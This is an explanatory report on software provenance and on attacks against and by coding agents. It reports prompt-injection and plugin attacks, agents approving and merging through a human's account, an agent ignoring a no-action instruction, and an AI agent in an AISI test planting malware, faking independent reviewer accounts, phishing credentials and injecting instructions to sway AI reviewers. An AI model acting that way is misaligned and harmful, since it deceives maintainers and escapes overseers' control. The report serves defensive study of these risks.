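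Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July, as *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing pull requests. Leaving reports unread for a month was risky, but in early August Stenberg knew of no harm from the pause and thought he would be surprised to learn of any. By October, though, he was describing every key maintainer as overloaded again.

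Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, and *Scrutinize our assessments* invites outsiders to help judge them. Stenberg concedes that each report still takes as much work as before, and that attackers have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The project takes security very seriously, but it accepted this small loss of security because its maintainers couldn't keep up.

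People often suggest charging for each report, but Stenberg expects that refunds and international payments would create more work. He would rather have companies that use curl pay for support, so that more developers could share the work. Of these measures, only paid support would add reviewers rather than limit access to them. Payments from existing customers already let some of the team work on curl full time. Curl kept supporting paying customers during the July pause, but this did not lead any worried companies to sign a contract.

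## Can records show who wrote, approved and built a change?

Maintainers who can't read every change carefully might instead check a change's provenance, the recorded evidence of who or what wrote, approved and built it. A computer can verify a record such as a signature or a test result almost instantly, however many changes arrive. Each record covers one step on the way to users, and people often think it proves more than it does.

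### Records of who wrote and approved a change

A signed commit carries a digital signature as well as the name its author typed in. A valid signature shows that someone with the signer's private key signed exactly that change, but not that they wrote it or even read it. An agent running on a developer's computer can often use the developer's key, and the resulting commit looks the same as one the developer signed personally.

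Labels naming an AI tool are only text. Some agents add a line crediting themselves as co-author, and the Linux kernel uses an "Assisted-by" line for a similar purpose. Few people have a reason to invent such a label, so one that appears is probably true, but a missing label is weak evidence that no AI tool was used.

Hosting platforms also record approvals. GitHub stores which account approved, when, and which revision (exact version of the code) it approved. A project can block merging until an account other than the author's has approved, which is what people usually mean by required review. The record proves that a second account approved, but not that a second person was using that account or that anyone read the change.

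### Records of the build and release

A build attestation is a signed record of the source used in a build, the system that ran the build and the cryptographic hash of the resulting file. Users can then reject a file whose attestation lists the wrong repository, although the attestation is only as reliable as the system that produced it.

With trusted publishing, a package registry such as PyPI, the main one for Python, accepts a project's releases from a specific workflow in a specific repository. The workflow identifies itself with a short-lived credential, so the project no longer needs a permanent upload password that someone could steal. Trusted publishing shows which workflow uploaded a release, but not whether the code in it is safe.

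With a reproducible build, users don't have to trust the builder. If several people independently build the same source and get identical files, the file almost certainly came from that source, unless an intruder reached all their machines or a tool they share. Builds often differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with them, for example because each one records the time, so making them reproducible takes work. SLSA gives the programming language Go as an example. People can trust the service that packages Go code because anyone can repeat its builds, and a database of fingerprints ensures that everyone gets the same file.

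SLSA sorts many of these controls into levels. The build levels came first, and SLSA (2025) added levels for source code in version 1.2.

| Level | Source | Build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control | An attestation exists, though anyone could have forged it |
| 2 | Nobody can rewrite the history, and the platform issues signed evidence of who changed what and when | A hosted build platform generates and signs the attestation |
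| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the project's own rules | Builds can't affect one another or reach the signing key |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches | – |

SLSA's *Source* requires a "trusted person" to be human. Automation can count as a "trusted robot" with permission for specific tasks, as long as no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent fits this definition awkwardly, because a developer may be unable to change the agent's code but can change what it does by typing a new instruction.

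SLSA lets projects exempt trusted robots from review, and gives Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, as an example. But in its list of threats, SLSA recommends that two people review even the changes that robots write. The stricter advice makes more sense for coding agents.

### The checks against three cases

In this table, "passes" means that the check would have raised no objection.

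| Check | xz | SolarWinds | Fedora agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commits | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AI label | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | A warning, if the agent had used one |
| One approval from someone else | Probably passes | Passes | Passed |
| SLSA source level 4 | Probably passes | Passes | Might have stopped it |
| Build attestation | Might have exposed the altered archive | Possibly false, or true but misleading | Passes |
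| Trusted publishing | Little help unless it also covers how the archive is made | Passes | Passes |
| Reproducible build | Catches it only if people start from the repository | Probably catches it | Passes |

In xz, the malicious commits would have passed a signature check because the attacker was a maintainer. The altered file in the release archive was never part of a commit, so commit signatures didn't cover it. At SolarWinds, honest developers could have signed every commit and the attack would still have worked, because the SUNSPOT malware changed the code only during the build.

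The Fedora agent could have signed its patch with a new key, but the signature would only have tied the patch to a GitHub account that Anaconda's maintainers didn't know. Signing could have been more useful afterwards, if the owner of the old account had signed his work with one key for years. Adam Williamson could then have asked him to sign a message with that key, which would have been much better evidence than a made-up word. A signed message wouldn't have helped if an intruder had taken over the owner's computer.

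An AI label is irrelevant to SolarWinds, and nobody has shown that AI wrote any of the xz backdoor. At Fedora, Anaconda's maintainers would have known from an honest label that their eager new contributor might be an AI agent.

If xz had required a second approval, Lasse Collin would have had to approve Jia Tan's test files. He would probably have done so, because they would have looked like a few more damaged files in a project that already had many. Under SLSA, review tools should show files in a form people can understand, such as a picture instead of its raw data, but there is no helpful way to display a deliberately damaged file. Whoever ran the Jia Tan account could also have tried to get a second account promoted to reviewer.

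SolarWinds' reviewers would have seen nothing suspicious. At Fedora, a maintainer did review the patch and eventually gave in. SLSA's level 4 is stricter here than ordinary required review because an outsider doesn't count as one of the two trusted people. A second maintainer would also have had to agree, and someone seeing the patch for the first time might have refused it.

The xz release archive is the kind of file that a build attestation should cover. SLSA classes an archive of source code as a package rather than as source, because someone makes it from other files. A hosted build from the repository would have left out the altered file unless Jia Tan had put it in the repository or the public build instructions, where others could have seen it. That would have helped, though perhaps only modestly, since half of the backdoor sat in the public repository for five weeks and nobody noticed.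 Distributions would also have had to refuse archives without an attestation, and Jia Tan could have put anything in an attestation produced on a home computer.

An attestation for the SolarWinds build could have been false. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes how, at level 2, an attacker who controls a build machine can get the platform to sign false provenance. But the intruders might not have needed to forge anything, because SUNSPOT swapped one source file after the build had begun. An attestation could have correctly named the source revision, the build system and the fingerprint of the backdoored product. Level 3 would have made the attack harder by isolating each build. However, the intruders had reached the server behind SolarWinds' temporary machines, and an attestation at any level depends on trusting that part of the build system.

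Trusted publishing would have accepted SolarWinds' updates because they came from the company's real build system. It wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who was authorised to publish. It could have helped with xz only if the approved workflow also had to build the release archive from the repository, and most of the protection would then have come from that requirement.

Reproducible builds are the clearest success in the table, because a second, clean build of Orion would probably have revealed the tampering at SolarWinds. They would have helped with xz only if people had rebuilt the release archive itself from the repository.

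The only mistake at Fedora was the decision to merge the patch. It would have passed all the build and publishing checks, because Anaconda's own team accepted, built and released it.

Provenance can show where code came from, but not whether its author meant well. SLSA states that it doesn't currently address reviewers who approve without reading, changes that only look harmless, or two trusted people who conspire. An older SLSA draft, *Source integrity threats*, calls two trusted people a proxy for what the software's producer intends, but in xz one of the project's trusted people was the attacker.

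Good records still help after something goes wrong. Fedora's bug tracker kept a history of the old account's actions, so Williamson could work out when the odd behaviour began. GitHub has since disabled the agent's main account, whose comments now appear under the placeholder name "ghost". According to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, this makes it difficult or impossible to reconstruct everything the agent did on GitHub.

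### When the account is a person's and the decision isn't

Approval records show who approved a change only if each account stands for one person. Coding agents often act through the account of whoever started them, so the person named in the log may never have read the change.

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how often this might have happened at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji is its technical lead and works with two software engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business protects its customers' data, and planned to use GitHub approvals as evidence that a second person had accepted each change. Meanwhile, Manji was running many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, mostly through his own GitHub account. Some sessions wrote code, some reviewed it and some merged it.

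The study covers all 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, of which 657 involved agents. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agent sessions, which went back to 14 September. For each merge, he checked whether another account had approved the exact revision merged and whether the required tests had passed on it beforehand. The figures below leave out 63 pull requests from a dependency bot.

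| Period in 2026 | Merges | Approved and tested first |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, when administrators could skip approval | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, with exceptions | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, with the rules fully on | 273 | 267 |

From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch met the requirements. Yet 71 of them (27%) rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the lead's account. In 57 of those, the change also carried a label showing that an agent had worked on it. GitHub's record looked like one person checking another person's work.

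Someone may still have read those 71 changes. Sometimes an agent was relaying Manji's decision, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which was which, and GitHub's records look the same in both cases.

The other 192 merges relied on the engineers' approvals, but these weren't purely human either. One engineer had agents read the diff (the list of changed lines), run the tests and draft the review, then checked the findings and decided what to post. "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line," the engineer told Manji. So even an approval that a person gave may involve less human review than an auditor would assume.

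The record of an approval also leaves out the reviewer's conditions. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the understanding that someone would fix a misleading figure before they were merged. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both without the fix.

Manji's account had administrator rights, so his agents could also change the rules they worked under. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, scripts repeatedly switched off enforcement during a declared emergency. Manji counts these as deliberate exceptions, so they aren't evidence of defiance by the agents. But anyone who checked the settings afterwards would have seen nothing wrong. Under SLSA's source levels, if a rule lapses, its record must restart from a later revision, which is a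 sensible way to stop people from hiding the gap.

In one earlier case, an agent did ignore its instructions. On 19 August, Manji told it to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. Of 45 corrections he later wrote for his agents, 35 were written instructions that no technical barrier enforced.

A record can also be wrong by accident. On 1 October the merge script logged four merges as having passed their tests, when three had failed and the fourth's tests hadn't started. The script had read a general status instead of the result of the required test. This was an ordinary programming mistake, but enforcement was off, so no other check was in place to catch it.

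The study covers one startup with three engineers, and only two weeks with the rules fully on. Manji ran the agents, chose which incidents to report, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. He also had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. So the 27% is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. Even with a small sample, though, the study establishes that a repository can meet its approval rule on every merge while its records can't show whether a person made the decision.

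Giving each agent its own account would help, but on GitHub it isn't enough, because the permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. Manji suggests requiring approval from a "code owner", a designated reviewer for part of the code, and naming only people as code owners. Agents could then comment, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule. Only people should be able to change the rules. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account, though the company planned to change this before its audit.

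### Letting an AI approve

If administrators let Copilot's approval count toward a merge, the record at least correctly shows that the approval came from Copilot. According to GitHub, administrators can also restrict which files Copilot may approve, and its approval lapses if someone adds a commit afterwards. Even when Copilot can't approve a pull request, its review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready.

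If a project restricts Copilot to certain files, the choice of files needs care. SLSA warns that exempting documentation from human review may let in a harmful file that only looks like documentation.

In late August, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The September announcement describes approvals without mentioning an exception for Copilot's own work. At a company that turned on both features, Copilot might therefore write a change and also give the approval needed to merge it. Counting that approval would be odd, because GitHub already refuses to count approval from the person who asked for the change.

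Anthropic draws the line elsewhere. According to Manji, its review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any.

### Are two AI approvals independent?

A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one missed. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one bad change in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one bad change in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same changes, one in ten still gets through. Related models probably fall somewhere in between, because they learned from much the same material. Likewise, if a model writes code based on a misunderstanding of how a library works, a related model reviewing that code may well share the misunderstanding.

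A reviewing model from another company should help catch mistakes that models from the same company share. But a developer who instructs both the agent that writes the code and the agent that approves it can still get a change merged alone, whichever companies made the models. Control of the agents therefore matters more than the choice of model for preventing a deliberate backdoor. SLSA treats one developer directing both agents as a case of one person controlling several accounts. It advises projects to keep track of anyone who can both approve changes and direct a privileged bot. It also advises them either to bar bots from contributing and reviewing or to require more human reviews.

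A review's value also depends on what the reviewer checks. Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews were useful when they compared a change with something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. One found a test that had passed in the automated system but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own computer. An agent could do the same kind of checking, which would make its review useful even if a related model had written the code. A person who only confirms an agent's findings may add less, because they will tend to miss whatever the agent missed.

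So projects should probably treat an AI approval like a passing test. They can require it before every merge, and a refusal may well save someone an hour, but an AI approval shouldn't replace approval by a second person.

### How widely projects keep these records

Required review is the most familiar of these checks, but many projects have only one maintainer and no second trusted person to review changes, so they couldn't reach SLSA's source level 4.

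AI labels are patchy even within one company. At Bashi AI, 170 of the 236 pull requests from the engineers' accounts (72%) had a label. Only 59 of the 487 from the lead's account (12%) did, although agents had opened almost all of the unlabelled ones that Manji could check. Counting labels would wrongly suggest that the lead used agents much less than the engineers did.

Some large organizations use build records. SLSA's case studies include Google and the Linux company SUSE, and most people who install Go packages benefit from Go's public fingerprints without doing anything. Progress is slower elsewhere. SLSA says it is difficult, if not impossible, to securely trace most software today back to its source. It recommends build level 3 for most releases, but acknowledges that this usually requires major changes to existing build systems. A package's level also doesn't cover its dependencies,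 so a program with excellent records can still include a library that has none.

A record also helps only if someone checks it, and few people will inspect an attestation before installing an update. SLSA suggests that registries check for them and reject any upload that didn't come from the project's official repository. That would protect users who have never heard of provenance, but the registry would still accept a bad change that the project had merged itself.

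## How have coding agents been turned against the people who use them?

Someone who wants to tamper with a project can target the coding agents its developers use, instead of gaining its maintainers' trust or breaking into its build machines.

Agents make attractive targets. To fix one bug, an agent may read the bug report, the project's documentation, a web page about the error and the output of several commands, and strangers can write most of that text. The agent acts with the permissions of whoever started it, which may include pushing code and using a company's cloud accounts. It also installs packages, which often run some of their code during installation. An email program displays text from strangers and a package manager installs software, but an agent does both and also chooses what to act on.

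*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) argues that people should treat an agent as untrusted code, not as a trusted co-pilot. That is sensible up to a point, but an agent that can't access anything private isn't much use for most paid programming work.

### The altered Claude Code extension

Anthropic offers its coding agent, Claude Code, as an extension for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, among other forms. Cursor, a competing AI code editor, can also run VS Code extensions. It distributes them through its own marketplace, which copies them from Open VSX, a public registry.

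On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace distributed backdoored copies of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the added code sent the attacker details of the user's computer and tried to enable remote login to it. The attacker put this code in front of the genuine program and left the rest unchanged, so Claude Code presumably kept working as usual and users had little reason to suspect anything.

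Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, says an attacker put altered copies of the official Claude Code extension directly on its marketplace's cache, a store of copies kept for faster downloads. It says Anthropic hadn't published the altered copies and Open VSX never had them. This is Cursor's own account, but it is probably right, because a company has little reason to clear a competitor and blame itself. The first reports made the problem sound wider. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) described the official extension as compromised. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026), citing BleepingComputer, says early reports also named npm, Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace, but Cursor later turned out to be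 the only source.

Reports also differed on the source of the figure of 5,000 people exposed. Bot Mutiny attributes it to BleepingComputer and says Cursor gave no figure, but The Hacker News quotes it from a public statement by Cursor, and it also appears in Cursor's notice. Much like the figure of 18,000 SolarWinds customers, it is an upper limit on how many people could have received an altered copy, and far fewer may have run one.

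The attack began when Fireworks, which trained and ran AI models for Cursor, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The key opened a store of agent traces, mostly from 2025, which recorded what agents had read and done. A few traces still contained credentials. The attacker used those to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials there, and used one of them to replace the extension.

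The evidence missing from the SolarWinds case suggests that projects should still log what their agents run. But an agent that reads a settings file may copy a password into its log, so the logs need as much protection as the passwords. The credentials exposed in the traces were enough to start the attack, although Cursor says that fewer than 0.01% of its customers were affected by that exposure.

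The backdoor mostly didn't work. Opening a computer to remote logins requires administrator rights, which the extension didn't have on most machines, and the attacker's code contained mistakes. The code still installed the attacker's login key and sent off the computer's details, and Cursor warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove everything. Anthropic had released a clean version by the next day. The Hacker News reported no sign of further malware on users' machines. The attacker did the clearest harm to Cursor and the customers whose data it held, by copying archived source code, support emails and some credentials that users had sent to support.

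This attack targeted delivery, so even perfect source code and a perfect build at Anthropic would not have prevented it. An automatic comparison of the cached files with the ones at Open VSX would probably have exposed the change within minutes, much as a second build would have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds.

### Amazon Q, a year earlier

In July 2025 an outsider got a change into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant for VS Code, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. The change included plain-English instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said an error kept the instructions from running and no customer resources were affected. People had installed the extension nearly a million times, although far fewer would have had that version.

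The outsider had used an access token with more permissions than it needed in the project's automation. This is the closest case so far to xz, because a real publisher shipped the harmful version through its normal channel. But the attacker spent days on it rather than years, and never had to earn anyone's trust.

Amazon and Cursor were both lucky that an attacker's mistakes prevented much of the damage. A more careful attacker would not have made those mistakes.

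Extension registries have had trouble with stolen access too. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs the Open VSX registry, confirmed in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that developers had accidentally left a small number of publishing tokens in public repositories, where anyone could have used them to publish or change an extension.

### Text that an agent mistakes for instructions

An attacker can use prompt injection without access to the agent's software. A language model receives its user's request, the files it opens and the output of its commands as one long text. The harness can label where each part came from, but the model still has to work out which parts are instructions it should follow.

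An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a bug report does so with the developer's permissions. A person would find it odd to see orders in a bug report, and a well-trained model will often treat them as odd too, but not always.

Bug reports are a convenient place for prompt injections because anyone can file one on most public projects. Injections inside a repository usually have to get past a maintainer first, unless the attacker owns the repository and waits for someone's agent to visit. They can then stay there for months and affect every agent that reads them. Agents can plant prompt injections too, as one did during a UK AI Security Institute test.

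Researchers have demonstrated several ways to turn coding agents against their users. Sharma and colleagues describe work by Bagmar and Saraf, who edited projects' setup instructions so that an agent would install a misspelled package, a version with a known vulnerability, or a package from an untrusted registry. Setup instructions suit this attack because an agent is supposed to follow them. Other researchers put harmful content in skills, which are packaged instructions that people add to an agent to teach it a task. These demonstrations show that such attacks can work, but not how often anyone has tried them on real users.

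A model can also mistake legitimate advice for an attack. Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, interrupts an agent that is about to declare an outdated dependency and gives it the latest release. Those releases were often newer than anything in DeepSeek's training data, and in 11 runs the model flagged the tool's advice as a possible prompt injection. It sometimes accepted the advice after checking the official source. In another case it rejected a real version as nonexistent.

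Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the same advice without voicing suspicion. Claude Code tells its model that the advice comes from a hook, which is a program the user has installed to run at set points. It also tells the model to treat hook feedback as coming from the user. The other harness, OpenCode, returned the advice as an unexplained error message. A model's trust in text may therefore depend heavily on how the harness labels it. Such labels are useful as long as nobody else can get text into the trusted channel.

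### Plugins and Plugin4Shell

A plugin gives an agent new abilities and usually inherits all of its permissions. Marketplaces tie each plugin to the exact version that was reviewed so that its owner can't swap in harmful code later. In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw it calls Plugin4Shell, which let plugin owners get around this protection in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the reviewed version but didn't check that they had received it. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the attack required no clicks from users and exposed even companies that had carefully reviewed their plugins. Four days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw, Microsoft had not yet shipped a fix, and Google didn't plan one because it was retiring Gemini CLI. AIR has an interest in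 making the flaw sound serious because it sells a product that protects against such attacks, but two vendors did change their software in response.

AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell as a vulnerability, so it belongs with the demonstrations. The company had earlier published a malicious skill of its own as an experiment, which it says gave it control of more than 26,000 agents. This suggests that many people install add-ons for their agents without looking at them closely, though the figure is not a count of crime victims.

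The sign-in process is another possible weak point. In *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents*, Oren and Edry (2026) showed in a laboratory that a known form of phishing also works against coding agents, using GitHub Copilot's command-line tool as their example. The attack abuses a sign-in method where the user approves access by entering a short code in a browser. Because it deceives the user rather than the model, better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't prevent it.

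### Do agents choose worse dependencies than people?

de la Garza, Aubakirova and Lackey (2026), in *Et Tu, Agent?*, an article from the investment firm a16z, repeat a striking figure: agents pick dependency versions with known vulnerabilities 50% more often than humans do. It comes from *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, which examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub repositories. For each package that a pull request added or updated, the researchers checked whether anyone had already published a vulnerability in that version.

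| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Versions added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Known-vulnerable versions among them | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Vulnerable choices with a safe version available | 87% | 83% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a major upgrade to fix | 37% | 13% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

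The 50% figure is correct, but the gap is less than one choice in a hundred. How hard the mistakes are to fix may matter more. Agents' bad choices needed a major upgrade almost three times as often, and projects tend to put off major upgrades because they often break existing code.

In the last row, agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. But the researchers warn that they don't know whether agents and people were doing the same kind of work, and the first two rows suggest they were not. Human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes, and ag
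ents' averaged fewer than two. Some of the human ones may have been large clean-ups meant only to replace old versions. If so, the difference in the last row mostly reflects which tasks people and agents were given.

The pull requests also date from July 2025 or earlier. In newer tests by Sharma and colleagues, agents kept their npm and Python packages up to date. Those tests measured something different, since an outdated version isn't always vulnerable, but today's agents probably do better on those two registries than the older figures suggest.

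An agent can pick an old version of a package without any attacker being involved, but when a model invents a package, an attacker can register the name and wait for an agent to install it. de la Garza and colleagues report that nearly 20% of the packages models recommended in one study did not exist. Sharma and colleagues cite research that generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, and give a rate of at least 5.2% for leading models. The two figures appear to come from the same research, with the higher one covering all the models. Since 43% of the invented names kept coming up, an attacker could make a good guess at which ones to register.

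One researcher demonstrated this with a harmless package that had about 30,000 downloads. Registries also count downloads by scanners and mirrors, so the number of developers fooled may be much lower. The models in the larger study are now old.

Real packages can contain malware too. In spring 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account for Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests with over 100 million downloads a week. The attacker left the library's source code alone and added one new dependency, which installed malware. Any agent or person who installed the newest version of Axios during the next three hours would have got the malware, even though the package was genuine and well known.

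### Malware that used the agents it found

Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, suffered a similar attack in August 2025. Attackers stole the project's publishing token and uploaded malicious versions to npm, where they stayed for about five hours. The malware collected passwords and access keys and posted them in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. Security researchers found more than a thousand working GitHub tokens in these repositories, where anyone could have copied and used them.

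In a new tactic, the malware looked for AI tools already on the computer, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and asked them to search for files worth stealing. Nobody had tampered with these tools. Because the malware ran under the user's account, its requests looked just like the user's own, though some of the tools refused them.

It isn't clear how much the agents contributed, since the malware also collected credentials without them. Having an agent do the searching saved the attackers some work and might be less likely to trigger security software. Because malware can run an installed agent, the agent can be a risk even when its owner isn't using it.

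### Isolation and narrower permissions

The most general defence is to run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only what the task needs. If the sandbox holds no cloud credentials, an attacker can't use prompt injection to steal them. Some sandboxes also take snapshots so that the user can undo the agent's changes. Snapshots would help against instructions like those in Amazon Q, because the user could restore deleted files, but they can't undo the theft of a password.

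Sandboxes also have gaps. Researchers now test how often models can break out of the common ones. An extension usually runs inside the editor, so a sandbox around Claude Code's commands would not have contained the code the attacker added on Cursor's marketplace. If a task needs the internet and a secret key, the sandbox has to allow both.

Narrow permissions limit the damage when other defenses fail. In the Cursor case, the remote login failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights. In the Amazon Q case, one token with too many permissions let an outsider alter an official release. Limiting a token takes little effort, yet Ogenrwot and colleagues identified workflows that an issue or comment could start, and most of them don't limit their tokens.

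Permission also depends on where a request comes from. After the attack, Cursor restricted more of its credentials so that they work only from the expected network location. This restriction would have made the key from Fireworks much less useful to whoever found it.

There are no success rates for these measures. The incidents show that particular limits helped or would have helped, but an attacker who knows about a limit will plan around it.

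### Waiting a few days before installing anything new

Many recent attacks were over within hours, so a developer or agent that refused any release less than a week old would have avoided them.

| Attack | Time until removal or discovery | Would a week's wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, 2026 | About 3 hours | Yes |
| Nx, 2025 | About 5 hours | Yes |
| Claude Code on Cursor's marketplace, 2026 | About 11 hours | Probably |
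| xz, 2024 | Just under five weeks | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months | No |

Cursor's case is less certain because the attacker replaced files in a cache. If a rule measures a version's age from its original release, an attacker with that kind of access could alter a version that is already old enough to pass.

Automated scanners inspect new packages immediately, so crude malware would probably still be discovered if everybody waited to install updates. de la Garza and colleagues say that the security company Socket flagged the malicious dependency in the Axios attack within six minutes. Their firm has invested in Socket, but scanners can still detect malware without anyone first falling victim to it. No scanner found the xz backdoor, however. Freund noticed it only because he was running a test version of Debian, and he would have missed it if he had waited for the stable release.

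Waiting also delays security fixes, a serious drawback now that attackers and researchers are finding so many flaws. Sharma and colleagues built a tool to shorten the wait for this reason.

### YUL

YUL is a hook that checks dependencies before a coding agent writes them into a project's files. It looks up each package in the package's registry. If the package doesn't exist or the version is outdated, YUL blocks the change and sends the agent a correction, and the agent tries again. Because YUL is ordinary software, the check doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. A guide from the Open Source Security Foundation instead suggests telling the agent to prefer the latest stable release, which the agent may not do.

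In Sharma and colleagues' tests with YUL installed, Claude Opus 5.5 first declared an outdated version in 42 runs and corrected it in 39 (93%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash corrected 52 of 54 (96%). In two of the five failures, DeepSeek treated the advice as untrustworthy. Two others involved a type of entry that YUL couldn't read, and in the fifth an agent kept an older version for compatibility. The tests used the ten most popular packages in each of six ecosystems, so they are weaker evidence about obscure ones.

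These are among the few measured results for any defence here, but they measure whether a package is up to date rather than whether it is safe. During the three hours of the Axios attack, YUL would have corrected an agent that tried to install the older, clean version. YUL also rejects invented package names only while they remain unregistered. Once an attacker registers one, its newest release passes.

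Bagmar and Saraf's hook is aimed more directly at attackers. It blocks installation commands that name a misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable package, and it caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios. Bagmar and Saraf designed both the hook and the scenarios, so a real attacker would probably get past it more often. The hook checks only installation commands, while YUL also checks what an agent types into a file.

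YUL's hook seems more valuable than the rule it currently enforces. A similar hook could require the newest release that is at least a few days old, with an exception for releases that fix a known vulnerability. Someone would have to decide who can declare an exception, because an attacker would want to label a malicious release as an urgent security fix. Similarly, Jia Tan's last release of xz came with a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors.

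YUL already helps protect against tampering with GitHub Actions by having the agent refer to each reusable step by its exact commit. Agents usually use a version label, which the step's owner can later move to different code. De la Garza and colleagues report that, in the same spring as the Axios attack, an attacker moved nearly all the version labels of Trivy, a popular vulnerability scanner, to malicious code. A project that had named an exact commit would have kept the clean version, provided its tools checked what they downloaded, which the agents in Plugin4Shell did not do.

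## Have agents tried to insert malicious code themselves?

People who wanted to do harm were behind the attacks on Cursor, Amazon Q and Nx. But in July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project without anyone asking it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing how well it could hack.

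### Four days in July

AISI had set the agent a capture-the-flag challenge, which required it to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent began with permitted methods. When those failed, it noticed that a machine in the network contacted GitHub, and it searched GitHub for a project the machine might be downloading. It chose myNetwork, a small project whose developer had nothing to do with the test.

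The evidence for a connection was very weak. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records. Those records were mostly lookups of common internet services, so a great many other developers would have matched too.

The agent opened a pull request that contained malware. It also emailed the maintainer and another developer, partly to get credentials that would have let it merge the change itself. On another of the maintainer's projects, it filed a bug report with a hidden prompt injection aimed at the maintainer's copy of Claude Code, but the injection failed.

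Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware in the pull request and warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code, said the malicious part was accidentally left over from private testing, and kept telling the maintainer to merge. A second account, also run by the agent, said it had independently reviewed the change and would find it useful. The agent timed its endorsements to look like separate opinions, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent was trying to put malicious code back in while claiming to have corrected an honest mistake.

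Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI agent, and that the two accounts' replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and found he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

AISI found out separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, the team had stopped every run. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time. AISI's *Incident Report* says the investigation found no resulting harm, but that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said the agent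 had "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception". The same report says GitHub suspended the fake accounts.

### How many times did it happen?

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two versions of the challenge. It then reviewed every run, more than 212,000 messages in all, and listed each action on the real internet that went beyond the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
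|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Only some of the 19 actions were attempts to plant code. Others included setting up malicious repositories and appealing against the suspension of an account. AISI says the actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one sustained effort by the agent that targeted myNetwork.

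Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five, but the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later runs found and used these, although the test wasn't designed to allow that.

Anthropic examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer used for the evaluation. In five, it anticipated that an AI would review its code and tried to embed instructions to sway the reviewer. This matters for projects that let an AI's approval count toward a merge, because an attacker can try to manipulate an AI reviewer through the code it reads.

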